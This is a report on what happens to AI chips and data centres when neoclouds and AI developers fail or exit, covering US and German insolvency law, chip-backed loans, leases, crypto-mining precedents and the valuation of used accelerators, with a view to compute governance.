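# Tracking and Governing AI Chips After Their Owner Leaves the Market

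## How AI firms leave the market and what they leave behind

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, is the best-known example, and Google's TPU is another. Serious AI work requires many chips working together. Manufacturers usually mount eight chips of the H100's generation in a server, a metal box that also holds ordinary processors, memory and network equipment. Each server draws about ten kilowatts. An AI data centre is a building with hundreds or thousands of these servers, plus the power supply, cooling and fast cabling that let them work as one machine.

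When an AI firm fails or sells up, its chips can remain usable and pass to someone else. In this report, "exit" means any event in which a holder gives up its AI chips, from bankruptcy to the routine replacement of old stock.

Four groups hold most of the world's accelerators. Hyperscalers, the few very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have the largest share. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out accelerators, usually bought with borrowed money. Sözcü's *Yapay zeka balonunda büyük temizlik* (2026) reports that ABI Research counts 696 neocloud data centres in 2026. Some AI developers own large sites, but most own little hardware and rent instead, according to a forecast by the research firm Gartner, reported in IT-Online's *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (2026). States are the fourth group, and their accelerators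 are mostly in national supercomputers and research centres.

The holder is whoever has physical control of a chip, and that is often neither the owner nor the user. For example, CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, has just raised money for a data centre at Dalton, Georgia. A special purpose vehicle (a separate company set up to own particular assets and borrow against them) took out the loan, CoreWeave runs the site with a partner, Core Scientific, and Meta will use the chips, according to UDN's *需求強！CoreWeave籌43.5億美元、認購金額破百億 成功壓低借款成本* (2026). If any one of these companies dropped out, the chips might stay where they are.

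### Why governments care where chips are

The standard argument for governing AI through its hardware comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. AI development needs data, algorithms and computing power. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models at almost no cost, which makes them very hard to control. A chip is a physical object, and the paper lists four properties that make it easier to govern:

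- Large-scale AI needs thousands of chips, often in one power-hungry place, so outsiders can detect it.
- An authority can keep a physical object out of someone's hands.
- Officials can count chips and measure what they can do.
- A handful of firms dominate the design of the chips, their fabrication and the supply of the machines that print their circuits, so a rule that binds those few firms reaches nearly every new chip.

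A government could use oversight of AI chips to see who is building what, steer computing power towards some uses, and enforce prohibitions. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international register of AI chips among other mechanisms, though they disagree about which mechanisms would be desirable. They also concede that this approach has limits. Better algorithms and hardware reduce the number of chips a given system needs, some dangerous specialised models need few chips to begin with, and controls give people a reason to evade them.

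Exits weaken this argument because supply is concentrated only for new chips. On the secondary market, where anyone other than the maker and its authorised first sellers can offer accelerators, the seller may be a liquidator, a bank or a broker, so there is no short list of firms to regulate. Chips may also be harder to detect once they are dispersed. Ten thousand chips in one building show up in local electricity demand, but the same chips spread over two hundred small server rooms may not.

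Counting chips of different kinds requires a common unit. US export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation, using whichever bit length gives the highest result. Nvidia rates the most powerful version of the H100 at about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. The chip does half as many operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. (Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high, which relies on skipping zeros in the data, but the rules use the lower figure.) The H100's TPP is more than three times the main US threshold of October 2023, which was 4,800. TPP depends only on a chip's design, so a four-year-old H100 from a bankrupt data centre has the same TPP as a new one, regardless of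 price.

### Kinds of exit

Anyone tracking chips needs to know whether a company's exit causes the hardware to move, change owner or only change user. In a liquidation, the company stops trading and an official sells everything it owns. In a reorganisation, the company keeps operating under court protection while it agrees new terms with its creditors, and it may sell some assets.

| Kind of exit | Do the chips move? | Does the owner change? | Does the user change? |
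|---|---|---|---|
| Liquidation | Often, unless one buyer takes the building too | Yes | Yes |
| Reorganisation | Rarely | Rarely, though control of the owning company may | Only if the company drops customer contracts |
| Sale of assets | Only if the buyer wants the chips without the site | Yes | Depends on whether the buyer keeps the contracts |
| Tenant hands back leased chips | Not if they sit in the lessor's data centre; yes if they sit in the tenant's | No | Yes |
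| Another firm hires away the staff | No | No | Often, some time later |
| Routine replacement | Often, though some firms keep old chips for lighter work | Only on resale | Usually |
| Forced exit by sanction | Depends on the order | Depends on the order | Usually |

Control of chips can change without the chips being sold. If lenders swap their debt for shares, or a buyer acquires the whole firm by purchasing its shares, the chips stay in place and the same company owns them, but different people run the company. A record that lists chips under the owner's company name would still look correct but would not show the change in control.

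AI firms can also lose key staff to a larger company. In March 2024 Microsoft recruited most of the staff of Inflection, an AI developer, without buying the company. That August, Google hired the founders of the chatbot company Character.AI, which continued operating without them. After such a deal, the original firm keeps its chips or its lease but has less use for them.

The most ordinary change, and probably the most common, is a change of user, which can happen even when nothing has gone wrong. CoreWeave's chief financial officer, Nitin Agrawal, expects about 130,000 of its chips to become available to rent out again in 2027, according to MarketBeat's *CoreWeave Sees Under $5 Billion in New Capital Needed for 2027 Backlog* (2026).

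Sanctions vary most in their effects. Placing a company on the Entity List, the US list of foreign parties that nobody may supply with controlled goods without a licence, stops new deliveries but leaves installed chips where they are. An order to divest can also require the owner to remove equipment. In May 2024 the US president ordered a Chinese-backed cryptocurrency miner to sell its site near a missile base in Wyoming and take its equipment away. The US export rules announced in November 2026 would, among other things, restrict the renting of advanced chips to Chinese companies from February 2027, a restriction that affects only the user. Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, IREN, NBIS Rally After Sell-Off* (2026) cites an estimate by the analysts SemiAnalysis that Chinese firms use around 300 megawatts of neocloud capacity in four Asian countries. If those firms leave, the chips stay in their racks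 until someone else rents or buys them.

### The credit squeeze of late 2026

In June 2026 Gartner (2026) described neoclouds as challengers to the hyperscalers' dominance, but in mid-October it forecast that over 80% of them would stop operating independently by 2030.

According to IT-Online's account of Gartner's reasoning, the owners of AI data centres would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover announced capital spending, financing costs and a 12% return, but Gartner expects the AI revenue attributable to those data centres to reach at most $3.6 trillion in that time. Hyperscalers can cover a shortfall from their other businesses for years, but neoclouds have to earn the money from renting chips. Gartner expects the chip rental market to grow from $66 billion in 2027 to $174 billion in 2030, which it considers too slow for most neoclouds to recover their costs before the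 next generation of chips replaces the current one.

The 80% figure includes consolidation, mergers and acquisitions, according to Asianet Newsable's *Gartner Warns $3.5 Trillion AI Investments In Jeopardy* (2026), so it is not a forecast of mass bankruptcy. Part of the $8.5 trillion is also profit for investors, and a company can miss its target return for years and still pay its lenders.

Other forecasters make similar but milder predictions. Sözcü reports that Forrester, another research firm, expects at least three weak neoclouds to be absorbed in mergers. ABI Research expects consolidation in 2027, but it also expects the number of neocloud sites to more than triple, to 2,247, by 2035. If fewer companies ran more sites, many chips would come under new control. In late October, Elon Musk wrote that debt had become almost unavailable to companies without substantial income from outside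 AI data centres, and that he did not expect many of the 200-plus neoclouds to survive. Hindustan Times' *Neocloud stocks fall as Elon Musk warns 200 AI infrastructure companies could collapse* (2026) points out that his company SpaceX competes with them.

Investors already saw a high risk that CoreWeave would default. A credit default swap is insurance on a borrower's debt. The buyer pays a yearly premium, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. On 15 October, a five-year swap on CoreWeave's debt cost about 1,038 basis points, or 10.38% of the insured sum per year, according to ABC Money's *CoreWeave Credit Default Swaps Hit Record 1,038bp* (2026). By 25 November the price was 1,314 basis points, or $131,400 a year to insure $1 million of debt. *KI-Schulden* (2026), an article on the German site AktienCheck, reports that this price corresponded to a 68% probability of default,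 according to Reuters data.

CoreWeave has caused concern because it owed $47.5 billion at the end of September, nearly $11 billion of it due in 2027, and its third-quarter operating profit of $207 million covered less than a quarter of its $846 million net interest bill. It had still met all its lenders' financial conditions, according to Globes' *הימורים על פשיטת רגל* (2026).

Using bank data, the financial data company Credit Benchmark came up with a far smaller figure. It put the chance of a neocloud defaulting within one year at 4.8%, Patrick Kulp reported for the trade publication IT Brew.

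The yearly premium on a swap should roughly equal the yearly chance of default multiplied by the share of the debt that creditors would lose. Dealers conventionally assume that bondholders get back 40 cents on the dollar and so lose 60. A premium of 13.14% then implies a default rate of 13.14 ÷ 0.6, or 21.9% a year. At that rate, the chance of default within five years is 1 − e^(−0.219 × 5), or about 67%, which is close to the published figure. Credit Benchmark's 4.8%, if it held for five years, would imply a five-year chance of about 22%.

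The different time spans therefore explain much of the gap, but 67% against 22% remains. Some of the remaining gap exists because CoreWeave is one heavily indebted company, while the 4.8% describes neoclouds in general. The rest is mostly because one figure is derived from the price of insurance and the other from banks' estimates. Insurance sellers charge extra for bearing a risk that would probably coincide with losses on other AI investments, and this mark-up raises the implied probability. The market is also thin enough for a few trades to move the price, as *KI-Schulden* warns. Banks' estimates are meant to predict how often borrowers will actually default and include no such mark-up, though they tend to change more slowly than prices.

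The implied default probability also depends on the assumed recovery of 40 cents on the dollar. CoreWeave has pledged many of its chips to particular lenders, so its other creditors might recover less. If they recovered 20 cents, the same premium would imply a default probability of about 56%.

A default can also be a missed payment that leads to new terms, without any chips being auctioned. Bettors on Polymarket, a prediction market, put the chance of an actual CoreWeave bankruptcy by 2029 at 28%, according to Protos' *Bond traders predicted CoreWeave crash a month early* (2026). Ryan Hoffman of Credit Benchmark told Kulp that he would expect a typical restructuring if a neocloud got into trouble. Gartner's Mark McDonald said that the assets would still exist and may be sold or come under new control, probably at a new price.

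### Short of money or short of customers

People in the industry mostly say that neoclouds have plenty of customers but lack money. Hindustan Times reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says so, that the neocloud Nebius expects to sell all the capacity it brings online in 2027, and that Iren, another neocloud, says customers are asking for several times what it could deliver that year. Huang and both companies stand to profit if investors believe these claims.

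Agrawal's figures are harder to dismiss. In the remarks MarketBeat reported, he said CoreWeave is renting out chips from Nvidia's 2020 and 2022 generations again at prices 30% to 50% above the original contracts. He also said Nvidia had agreed to take computing power under a $6 billion contract that let CoreWeave reclaim it, and that CoreWeave has given all of that capacity to other customers. He was marketing a loan at the time, so his claims should be discounted somewhat. But old chips should be the first to lose customers in a glut, so their rising rents are hard to reconcile with one. Greg Clark of GDT, a firm that advises business customers, also told Kulp that capacity is very hard to find.

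John Lovelock, Gartner's chief forecaster, holds the opposite view: there is already more computing capacity than demand, and AI companies give much of their output away free, Asianet Newsable reports. Part of the disagreement is over how to count AI developers that rent computing capacity with investors' money. They are paying customers today, but a forecaster looking at 2029 may doubt that their demand will last. OpenAI is the obvious test of whether it will. It accounts for about a sixth of CoreWeave's $132.5 billion of contracted future revenue, and in early December the Wall Street Journal reported that it was running nearly 20% short of its internal revenue target for the quarter, according to *CoreWeave Aktie* (2026), also on AktienCheck.

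Evidence up to 4 December suggests that demand exceeds supply for now, but it is less clear how long tenants can pay. Lenders seem to agree and have become selective. That week CoreWeave drew more than $10 billion of orders for a $4.35 billion loan secured on the chips for Meta, and the cost of insuring its debt fell by over two percentage points, though it was still more than double June's level, UDN reports. Neoclouds without a tenant like Meta find it harder to borrow. Hewlett Packard Enterprise's chief executive said in November that the company's finance arm had not lent to any neoclouds, according to International Business Times' *Nebius Stock Plunges 11% Toward 52-Week Low* (2026). The analyst firm GlobalData expects neoclouds without strong backers to have to merge or find a buyer, according to IT-Online's *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* (2026),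 published on 2 December. It expects this to happen sooner if the planned stock-market listings of two larger neoclouds, Nscale and Lambda, go badly.

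## Who takes the chips and the buildings

A hypothetical neocloud runs 10,000 chips in a rented building. It owns 1,000 of them outright. A subsidiary owns 6,000 and has borrowed against them, a leasing company owns 2,000, and a customer owns the remaining 1,000 and pays the neocloud for space, power and maintenance. The chips sit side by side in identical racks. If the neocloud goes bankrupt, it clearly has the right to sell only its own 1,000 chips and its shares in the subsidiary.

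A bankrupt company's estate is the property it leaves for its creditors. *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, by Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, explains that bankruptcy does not enlarge a company's property rights, and that a US court can approve sales only of things the estate owns. The paper's examples are datasets and trained models, but the same rules govern hardware.

### Who owns the chips

Five kinds of owner are possible, and each leads to a different outcome:

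- If the failed firm owned the chips, they join its estate, though a lender often has first claim on the proceeds.
- If a leasing company owned them, it can expect either rent or the return of the chips.
- If a special purpose vehicle owned them, they should stay out of the bankruptcy, and the vehicle's lenders decide what happens next.
- If a cloud provider owned them, the failed firm was only buying computing time, and the provider rents the same chips to someone else.
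- If the failed firm was a host, looking after machines that its customers owned, the customers have to collect them or come to terms with whoever runs the site next.

The building may have yet another owner. *Financing the AI Infrastructure Boom*, a survey of these deals by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that Meta's planned Hyperion data centre in Louisiana belongs to a special purpose vehicle. The investment firm Blue Owl holds 80% of the vehicle and Meta holds 20%. The vehicle borrowed about $27 billion and leases the site to Meta. If Meta left, the vehicle would still own the building, and Meta might owe the vehicle's investors up to $28 billion because it promised to compensate them if the site's value falls below a set level. Meta would still own any chips it had bought and installed there.

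### Developers with no chips to sell

Character.AI, the chatbot company whose founders Google hired in 2024, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It filed under Chapter 11, a US procedure that lets a company reorganise or sell itself. It spent $56.1 million on computing between January and August, according to Reuters figures in Business Today's *Character.AI bankruptcy explained*. That is about $7 million a month, but its monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million. It owed more than $4 million to Google, its cloud computing supplier since 2023.

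Character.AI had its app, brand, users and technology to sell. Disney bid $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* (Abraham, 2026) describes Disney as the "stalking horse", a bidder whose early offer sets the minimum price for an auction. By then 66 of the 86 employees had gone to Disney, which expects to pay them $180 million over three years, according to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*. Attorneys general from 41 states objected that the hiring had put other bidders at a disadvantage, but the judge let the sale process continue.

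On 2 December Character.AI announced the winners. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that Smirks and Pangs, a new company backed by the venture fund Octave, is to buy the app and the business for $24.7 million in cash, and Disney is to get its licence for the $20 million it first offered. Both sales still need a judge's approval, and the hearing is set for 7 December.

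Press accounts of the two deals mention no hardware. Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* says the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, will keep running the platform, so it will need computing power. It may want to take over one of Character.AI's cloud contracts. Section 365 of the US Bankruptcy Code allows this, but someone must first pay the arrears on the contract or satisfy the court that payment will follow promptly. This requirement gives an unpaid cloud provider a strong position.

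A provider may also be able to block the transfer. Some contracts, mainly licences of patents, copyrights and trademarks, cannot pass to a new party without the other side's consent. US courts disagree about whether a bankrupt company can even keep such a contract, as Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) explains. Under the "hypothetical test", the company cannot keep the contract if the law would bar a transfer, even when it plans none. Under the "actual test", it cannot keep the contract only if it intends to transfer it. Delaware, where Character.AI filed, is in a circuit that uses the hypothetical test. Whether the rule applies to a cloud contract probably depends on how much of the contract is a software licence and how much is ordinary service.

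Builder.ai, a British start-up once valued at about $1.5 billion, went straight to liquidation in June 2025 after creditors seized most of its cash, according to Bloomberg Law's *Builder.ai Files for Bankruptcy After Creditors Seize Accounts* (2025). The press reported at the time that it owed Amazon about $85 million and Microsoft about $30 million, largely for cloud services. The cloud companies lost money but had no chips to recover.

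Much larger developers also depend on other companies' chips. Anthropic rents from SpaceX, and their original agreement covered about 325,000 Nvidia chips at the Colossus and Colossus II data centres. According to CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic*, Musk described it in May as a 180-day lease that either side could end after that period with 90 days' notice. 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026), citing Anthropic's updated prospectus, reports that the companies have since amended their contracts, which now run to 2029 and allow for up to $120.5 billion of spending. If Anthropic stopped renting, SpaceX could use the chips for its own Grok models or find another tenant.

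### Loans secured on chips

A security interest is a lender's legal claim on particular goods, which lets the lender take them if the borrower defaults. In May 2024 CoreWeave arranged a $7.5 billion loan, led by the investment firm Blackstone and secured by CoreWeave's chips and customer contracts. Quinn Emanuel reports that interest averaged about 11% and that repayments began in January 2026. The borrower was a subsidiary, CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. IV, whose business is to own the chips and receive the customers' payments.

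This structure gives lenders a reason to leave the chips in place after a default, because a cluster with a paying customer is usually worth more to them running than dismantled. Lenders to a vehicle like this typically also have a claim on its shares. By taking the shares, they would gain the chips and contracts together without moving any hardware, though they would then need CoreWeave or a replacement to keep the machines running. Once the customer contracts end, lenders lose this reason to leave the chips in place.

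CoreWeave disclosed in September 2025 that Nvidia must, until April 2032, buy any of CoreWeave's data-centre capacity that customers leave unused. The order had an initial value of $6.3 billion, so it is probably the $6 billion Nvidia contract that CoreWeave's finance chief mentioned. It commits Nvidia to buying computing time but doesn't require it to buy the chips. The sum is small beside CoreWeave's $47.5 billion of debt, but it gives lenders some prospect of income from a site that has lost its tenant.

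Nvidia's support for neoclouds goes beyond this one contract. Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, IREN Bounce Overnight After Brutal Week* cites a report in The Information that Nvidia is helping them with easier credit terms, site selection and $20 billion in leases. If many of them failed, Nvidia could therefore have some say in who took over, as a creditor or a party to the leases.

If a borrower defaults and has not filed for bankruptcy, US commercial law allows the lender to take the goods without a court order, provided it does not breach the peace. The lender must then sell them in a commercially reasonable way. It may also disable equipment and sell it from the borrower's premises. In practice, the owner of a guarded data centre can refuse entry, so the lender needs a court order or the owner's agreement, and the operator or landlord still has the chips until they are removed.

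The best list of the chips at this stage is usually in the lender's private files. The public record is a short notice filed with a state office. It names the borrower and the lender and may describe the collateral only as "all assets".

Lenders use special purpose vehicles to keep the chips out of the parent company's bankruptcy. The parent's creditors can argue that it never truly sold the chips to the vehicle and was instead borrowing against them. Quinn Emanuel warns that if the court agrees, the chips go back into the parent's estate. Courts can also pool the assets and debts of the parent and the vehicle, though they rarely do. The vehicle itself may file for bankruptcy. In 2009 the shopping-centre owner General Growth Properties took many solvent vehicles into Chapter 11 with it, and the judge refused to dismiss their cases.

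Vehicles do not stop a default from spreading either. Most data-centre loans contain a cross-default clause, under which a default on one loan counts as a default on others. Quinn Emanuel writes that one default at CoreWeave, for example, could put all the company's credit facilities in default and stop its rent payments to the vehicles that own its buildings. Several groups of lenders might then claim different racks in the same hall at the same time.

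### Leased chips

Under a lease, the lessor keeps legal ownership. In January 2026 the investment firm Apollo announced $3.5 billion of funding for an investment vehicle called Valor Compute Infrastructure, which was buying $5.4 billion of equipment, including Nvidia chips, and leasing it to Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. Nvidia was one of the vehicle's investors. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, which rents computing power to others, so a chip in such an arrangement can be owned by one company, run by a second and used by a third.

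US law treats a contract as a loan, even if it is called a lease, when the customer cannot cancel it and either the term covers the rest of the equipment's economic life or the customer can buy the equipment at the end for a nominal sum. The lessor then lacks the protection of a true lease. A five-year lease on a new AI chip is hard to classify because people in the industry disagree about how long the chips will go on earning money. The longer old chips remain useful, the more such a contract looks like a true lease.

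Under a true lease, the lessor keeps ownership of the chips, and a bankrupt customer must eventually pay the rent or give them back. If the court decides the deal was actually a loan, the lessor becomes one lender among several, and the estate may be able to sell the chips over its objections. A lessor that never filed a public notice of its interest could then lose its priority and share what is left with the unsecured creditors, so careful lessors file a notice even when they believe the lease is a true one.

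### Chapter 11

If the invented neocloud files for Chapter 11, its managers normally stay in charge under the court's supervision, and its technicians keep the racks running. An automatic stay immediately bars anyone from collecting old debts from the company or taking property it owns or possesses. The leasing company therefore needs the court's permission to retrieve its 2,000 chips, as does the customer that owns 1,000. The subsidiary's 6,000 chips are outside the estate, but they sit in racks that the neocloud runs, so the subsidiary's lenders would probably need permission to remove them too.

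Lenders dislike waiting because chips lose value. Suppose the company owes a lender $80 million, secured on chips worth $100 million, and the chips lose $2 million in value a month. The lender is fully covered for ten months and loses money after that. The lender can ask the judge for "adequate protection", often monthly payments that make up for the decline. If the company cannot provide it, the judge can lift the stay and let the lender take the chips. The judge can also lift the stay if the company owes more than the chips are worth and does not need them to reorganise. Disputes over the chips' value would probably come early in any neocloud's case.

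The company also has to decide which contracts to keep. In Chapter 11, it must start meeting its equipment lease obligations after 60 days, even if it hasn't decided whether to keep the equipment. It has 120 days to decide about a lease on a building, and the judge can add another 90. If it gives up the building, it has to move every chip out or sell the chips to the next occupier. It can also drop customers' contracts, which would leave the chips in place and free them for another user.

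Most companies that cannot be rescued whole sell their assets under section 363. The company usually finds a first bidder, holds an auction and asks the judge to approve the result. If one of several legal conditions is met, such as the lender's consent, the buyer takes the assets free of earlier claims, and the lender's claim moves to the money from the sale. Whether the buyer may lawfully receive or export the chips is a separate question.

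Lenders can also bid, using the debt they are owed instead of cash. A lender owed $80 million can generally bid up to that amount, and it becomes the owner if nobody offers more. A bank or investment fund that has never run a data centre can acquire thousands of chips this way, and would probably hire an operator or look for a buyer.

These sales can be quick. In Character.AI's case, there are eight weeks between the filing and the hearing on the final sale. A quick sale helps owners whose assets lose value every month, but it leaves little time to check thousands of serial numbers or a buyer's background.

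The company keeps the inventory. Its filings are public but vague, and the rules for them do not require serial numbers. It must file schedules of its property, where one line can cover thousands of servers, and list equipment leases separately. It must also disclose property it holds for others, such as a hosting customer's machines. After a sale outside the ordinary course of business, the court rules require an itemised statement of what the company sold, to whom and for how much, unless that is impracticable. The statement can give a single price for a bulk sale.

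A trustee or creditors may be able to recover chips that a company transferred shortly before filing for bankruptcy. Quinn Emanuel lists claims they could bring, for instance when the company moved chips into a separate legal entity for less than they were worth. Federal law covers such transfers if they were made within two years before the filing, and state laws often cover a longer period. A buyer who paid a fair price in good faith can usually keep the chips.

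### Liquidation and abandonment

In Chapter 7, the US liquidation procedure, a trustee replaces the managers. The trustee, usually a lawyer or an accountant in private practice, has legal control of the estate's chips from the start. Keeping physical control is harder, because most of the technicians may have left by then and someone has to pay for electricity, cooling and guards. The trustee may hire former staff, ask the landlord to look after the site or bring in an auctioneer. Equipment leases end after 60 days unless the trustee chooses to keep them or the court allows more time. In the invented case, the leasing company would probably get its 2,000 chips back then.

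A trustee must file a complete inventory within 30 days of taking office unless the company has already filed one. The trustee often has to rely on the asset records the company left. If the company's own chips are mixed up in those records with leased chips or a customer's chips, the trustee has to work out who owns what, rack by rack.

Section 554 allows a trustee to abandon property that is a burden or has little value to the estate, which can include valuable chips. If lenders have claims of $300 million on a group of chips that would fetch $250 million, a sale brings nothing for the other creditors. The trustee has little reason to spend money storing and selling the chips, and can abandon them unless the lenders agree to share some of the proceeds with the estate. After that, the lenders can usually take the chips.

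Older chips that no lender wants are easier to lose track of. Property that the trustee abandons normally goes back to the company, as does anything listed in the schedules that the trustee has not dealt with when the case closes. By then the company may be a shell with no staff. The racks remain in a landlord's building, and the landlord wants the space. Bankruptcy law does not require anyone to record what happens to the chips afterwards.

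| Stage | Who usually has the chips | Who keeps the inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Default, before any court case | The operator or the landlord | The lender, in private files |
| Repossession | The lender's agent, or the same data centre under a new contract | The lender |
| Chapter 11 | The bankrupt company | The company, in public but general schedules |
| Section 363 sale | The company until closing, then the buyer | The company reports the sale; after that, only the buyer |
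| Chapter 7 | The trustee, often through a landlord or a contractor | The trustee |
| Abandonment | Whoever is left with the building, or a lender | Often nobody |

### The German procedure

German law puts an outsider in control sooner. When a German court opens ordinary insolvency proceedings, it usually appoints an administrator, who replaces the managers and takes possession of the company's property. Someone who truly owns an item, such as a lessor, can demand it back. German lenders often take formal title to a company's machines as security while the company goes on using them, but insolvency law treats this as a secured loan. An administrator who has the machines may sell them, and then pays the lender after deducting costs, normally 9% of the proceeds.

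The German procedure also produces a more detailed list of assets, because the administrator must record each item in the estate, while a US company may give only a general description. But only the parties to the case have a right to inspect the German list, while anyone can read a US court docket. Germany also has no public register of security interests in machines, so before a company fails, an outsider cannot find out which lender has a claim on which chips.

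None of this helps if a company closes without going through insolvency. Genesis Cloud, a Munich neocloud that rented out Nvidia chips from Nordic data centres, apparently closed with little public record, and there seems to be no public account of who owned its servers at the end or where they went. A firm that can pay its debts, or that sells its equipment privately before winding up, does not need an administrator. Small neoclouds that close this way may be harder to follow than large ones that collapse.

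### Evidence from crypto-mining

No large neocloud has yet gone through a bankruptcy from filing to final sale. The nearest completed cases come from bitcoin mining, where companies also borrowed heavily to fill power-intensive buildings with specialised machines. Many failed when the bitcoin price fell in 2022.

Compute North ran sites where other companies kept their cryptocurrency mining machines. It filed for Chapter 11 in September 2022, and a lender, Generate Capital, took over its sites at Granbury in Texas and Kearney in Nebraska. In December 2023 the mining company Marathon agreed to buy both for about $179 million, or roughly $460,000 for each of their 390 megawatts. Marathon already had machines at Granbury, and these could stay in place while the site passed from operator to lender to customer in little more than a year.

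A company can use special purpose vehicles to separate its machines from its sites, as the neocloud Iren did when it was a bitcoin miner called Iris Energy. In 2022, its subsidiaries defaulted on about $103 million of loans secured on mining machines. The lender, NYDIG, could pursue the subsidiaries and their machines, but the parent kept its sites, stayed in business, and later filled some of the sites with Nvidia chips. Lenders to a neocloud's special purpose vehicles could face the same outcome if they hold the chips and the neocloud controls the electricity.

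Core Scientific filed for Chapter 11 in December 2022 and also gave machines to a lender, transferring about 27,000 mining machines to NYDIG to settle a debt of $38.6 million. It came out of bankruptcy in January 2024 with most of its sites, and within months it had signed long contracts to host CoreWeave's AI chips. The sites turned out to be far more valuable than the machines, although nobody could have been sure of that in 2022.

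Ownership was harder to sort out at NFN8, which leased mining machines from more than 250 lessors. Its failure left machines stranded at sites run by a separate hosting company. A lessor in that position has title but must identify its machines, prove it owns them and persuade the host to release them. The host may be owed money and have little reason to hurry. With 250 lessors, the cost of sorting out ownership could exceed the value of many individual claims. An AI firm that financed its chips through many small investors could face the same problem.

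Poolin's bankruptcy mostly concerns sites. The company, once a large mining pool, filed for Chapter 11 in July 2026 with $173.1 million of liabilities, nearly all owed to about 11,700 users of its digital wallet, according to *Poolin files Chapter 11, seeks $52M sale amid $163.7M IOUs*.

The first bid for two sites in West Texas, Pyote and Tarbush, was $52 million. Even if creditors received all of it, they would recover only about 30 cents on the dollar. According to the same article, mining sites can keep running under new owners after the companies that built them fail.

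These cases are a better guide to what happens to buildings than to what happens to chips. A mining machine does one kind of calculation and works alone, so a lender can unplug 27,000 of them and run them in any basic building with cheap power. AI chips earn the most when many are connected by fast cables, and the newest ones come in liquid-cooled racks that weigh more than a tonne. AI lenders are therefore more likely to leave chips where they are. Miners also had no customers on long contracts, whereas CoreWeave's lenders have a claim on its customers' payments.

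In 2022 the price of mining machines fell along with the price of bitcoin, just as lenders were repossessing the machines. In late 2026, by contrast, customers are still renting old AI chips at rising prices. If AI demand fell sharply, the situation would be much closer to that of the mining lenders, and the sums would be far larger. The mining loans above were mostly in the tens of millions of dollars, while CoreWeave's debts are in the tens of billions.

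### Sites with power and half-built sites

A data centre's grid connection can take years to obtain, and a new owner of the site can often use it at once. The land, the substation and much of the cooling also outlast several generations of chips. This is why former mining sites found new uses so quickly, and why a landlord whose tenant fails may fare better than the lender who financed the tenant's chips. But the power supply depends on contracts with a utility or a generator, and a buyer may need the supplier's agreement or have to put down a new deposit.

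Quinn Emanuel is more pessimistic about AI buildings. Their cooling, wiring and layout suit racks of AI chips, and converting them to ordinary cloud computing is expensive. If demand for AI computing shrank, they might have few other uses and sell for little. This is a fair objection to treating a site as safe collateral in an AI slump, but it is weaker when one neocloud fails and others are short of capacity, because the next tenant will probably want the same kind of building. Even then, a hall built for air-cooled servers may need costly work before it can take the latest racks.

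Some sites already have a replacement tenant lined up. TeraWulf, a former bitcoin miner, borrowed $3.2 billion for a data centre at Barker, New York, which the neocloud Fluidstack is to lease for ten years. Google has agreed to either pay a termination fee or take over the leases if Fluidstack defaults or becomes insolvent, Quinn Emanuel reports. Google has made similar promises worth more than $5 billion in total. If Fluidstack failed, Google could take control of several sites without bidding at an auction.

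Half-built sites are riskier. Developers usually pay for construction with loans of two to five years and plan to replace them with longer-term debt once tenants are paying rent. If the building is late or the tenant leaves, the developer may not be able to get the longer-term loan. The lender can then ask a court to appoint a receiver, an independent manager who takes custody of the site and can sell it or find someone to finish it. Unpaid builders may also have claims on the property. A buyer gets land, permits, perhaps some transformers and a place in the queue for power. The utility may withdraw that place if the project misses its deadlines.

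A tenant may leave if power for the site is delayed. Microsoft pulled out of a deal with Nscale for a UK data centre after power constraints delayed the site, according to Asianet Newsable. An unfinished building with a firm grid connection may attract another developer, but the owner has much less to sell if the site is still waiting for power.

The chips meant for an unfinished site may never arrive. Under US commercial law, a seller that learns its customer is insolvent can refuse to deliver except for cash, and can stop goods already on their way. Nvidia or a server maker could then sell the chips to another customer. But chips that arrived early may still be boxed in a warehouse when the developer fails. They are easier to move than chips installed in a working data centre, and the warehouse operator may be the only party that knows exactly how many there are.

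## How used accelerators are valued and sold

Whoever ends up with the chips after an exit has to run, sell or scrap them. Regardless of what the first owner paid, running a chip makes sense while its hourly rent multiplied by its utilisation (the share of hours that customers pay for) exceeds the hourly cost of electricity, cooling, space, staff and repairs.

A used chip's value is the sum of its future yearly margins, discounted because later money is worth less than money now, plus what the chip will fetch as scrap:

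value = Σ [8,760 × (rent × utilisation − hourly cost) ÷ (1 + d)^t] + scrap ÷ (1 + d)^T

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, d is the yearly return the buyer wants, t is the year number, and T is the last year.

If a chip rents for $2 an hour and is rented 70% of the time, it brings in an average of $1.40 an hour. If it costs 70 cents an hour to keep running, whether or not anyone is using it, it earns 70 cents an hour after costs, or $6,132 a year. For a buyer who wants a 15% annual return, three more years of those earnings are worth $5,332, $4,637 and $4,032 today, or about $14,000 in total, not counting the chip's scrap value.

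If rent falls from $2 to $1.50 and running costs stay the same, the margin halves, and so does the chip's value, to about $7,000. At a rent of $1, the owner only breaks even. The price of a used chip can therefore change by a larger percentage than its rent, provided buyers expect the new rent to last.

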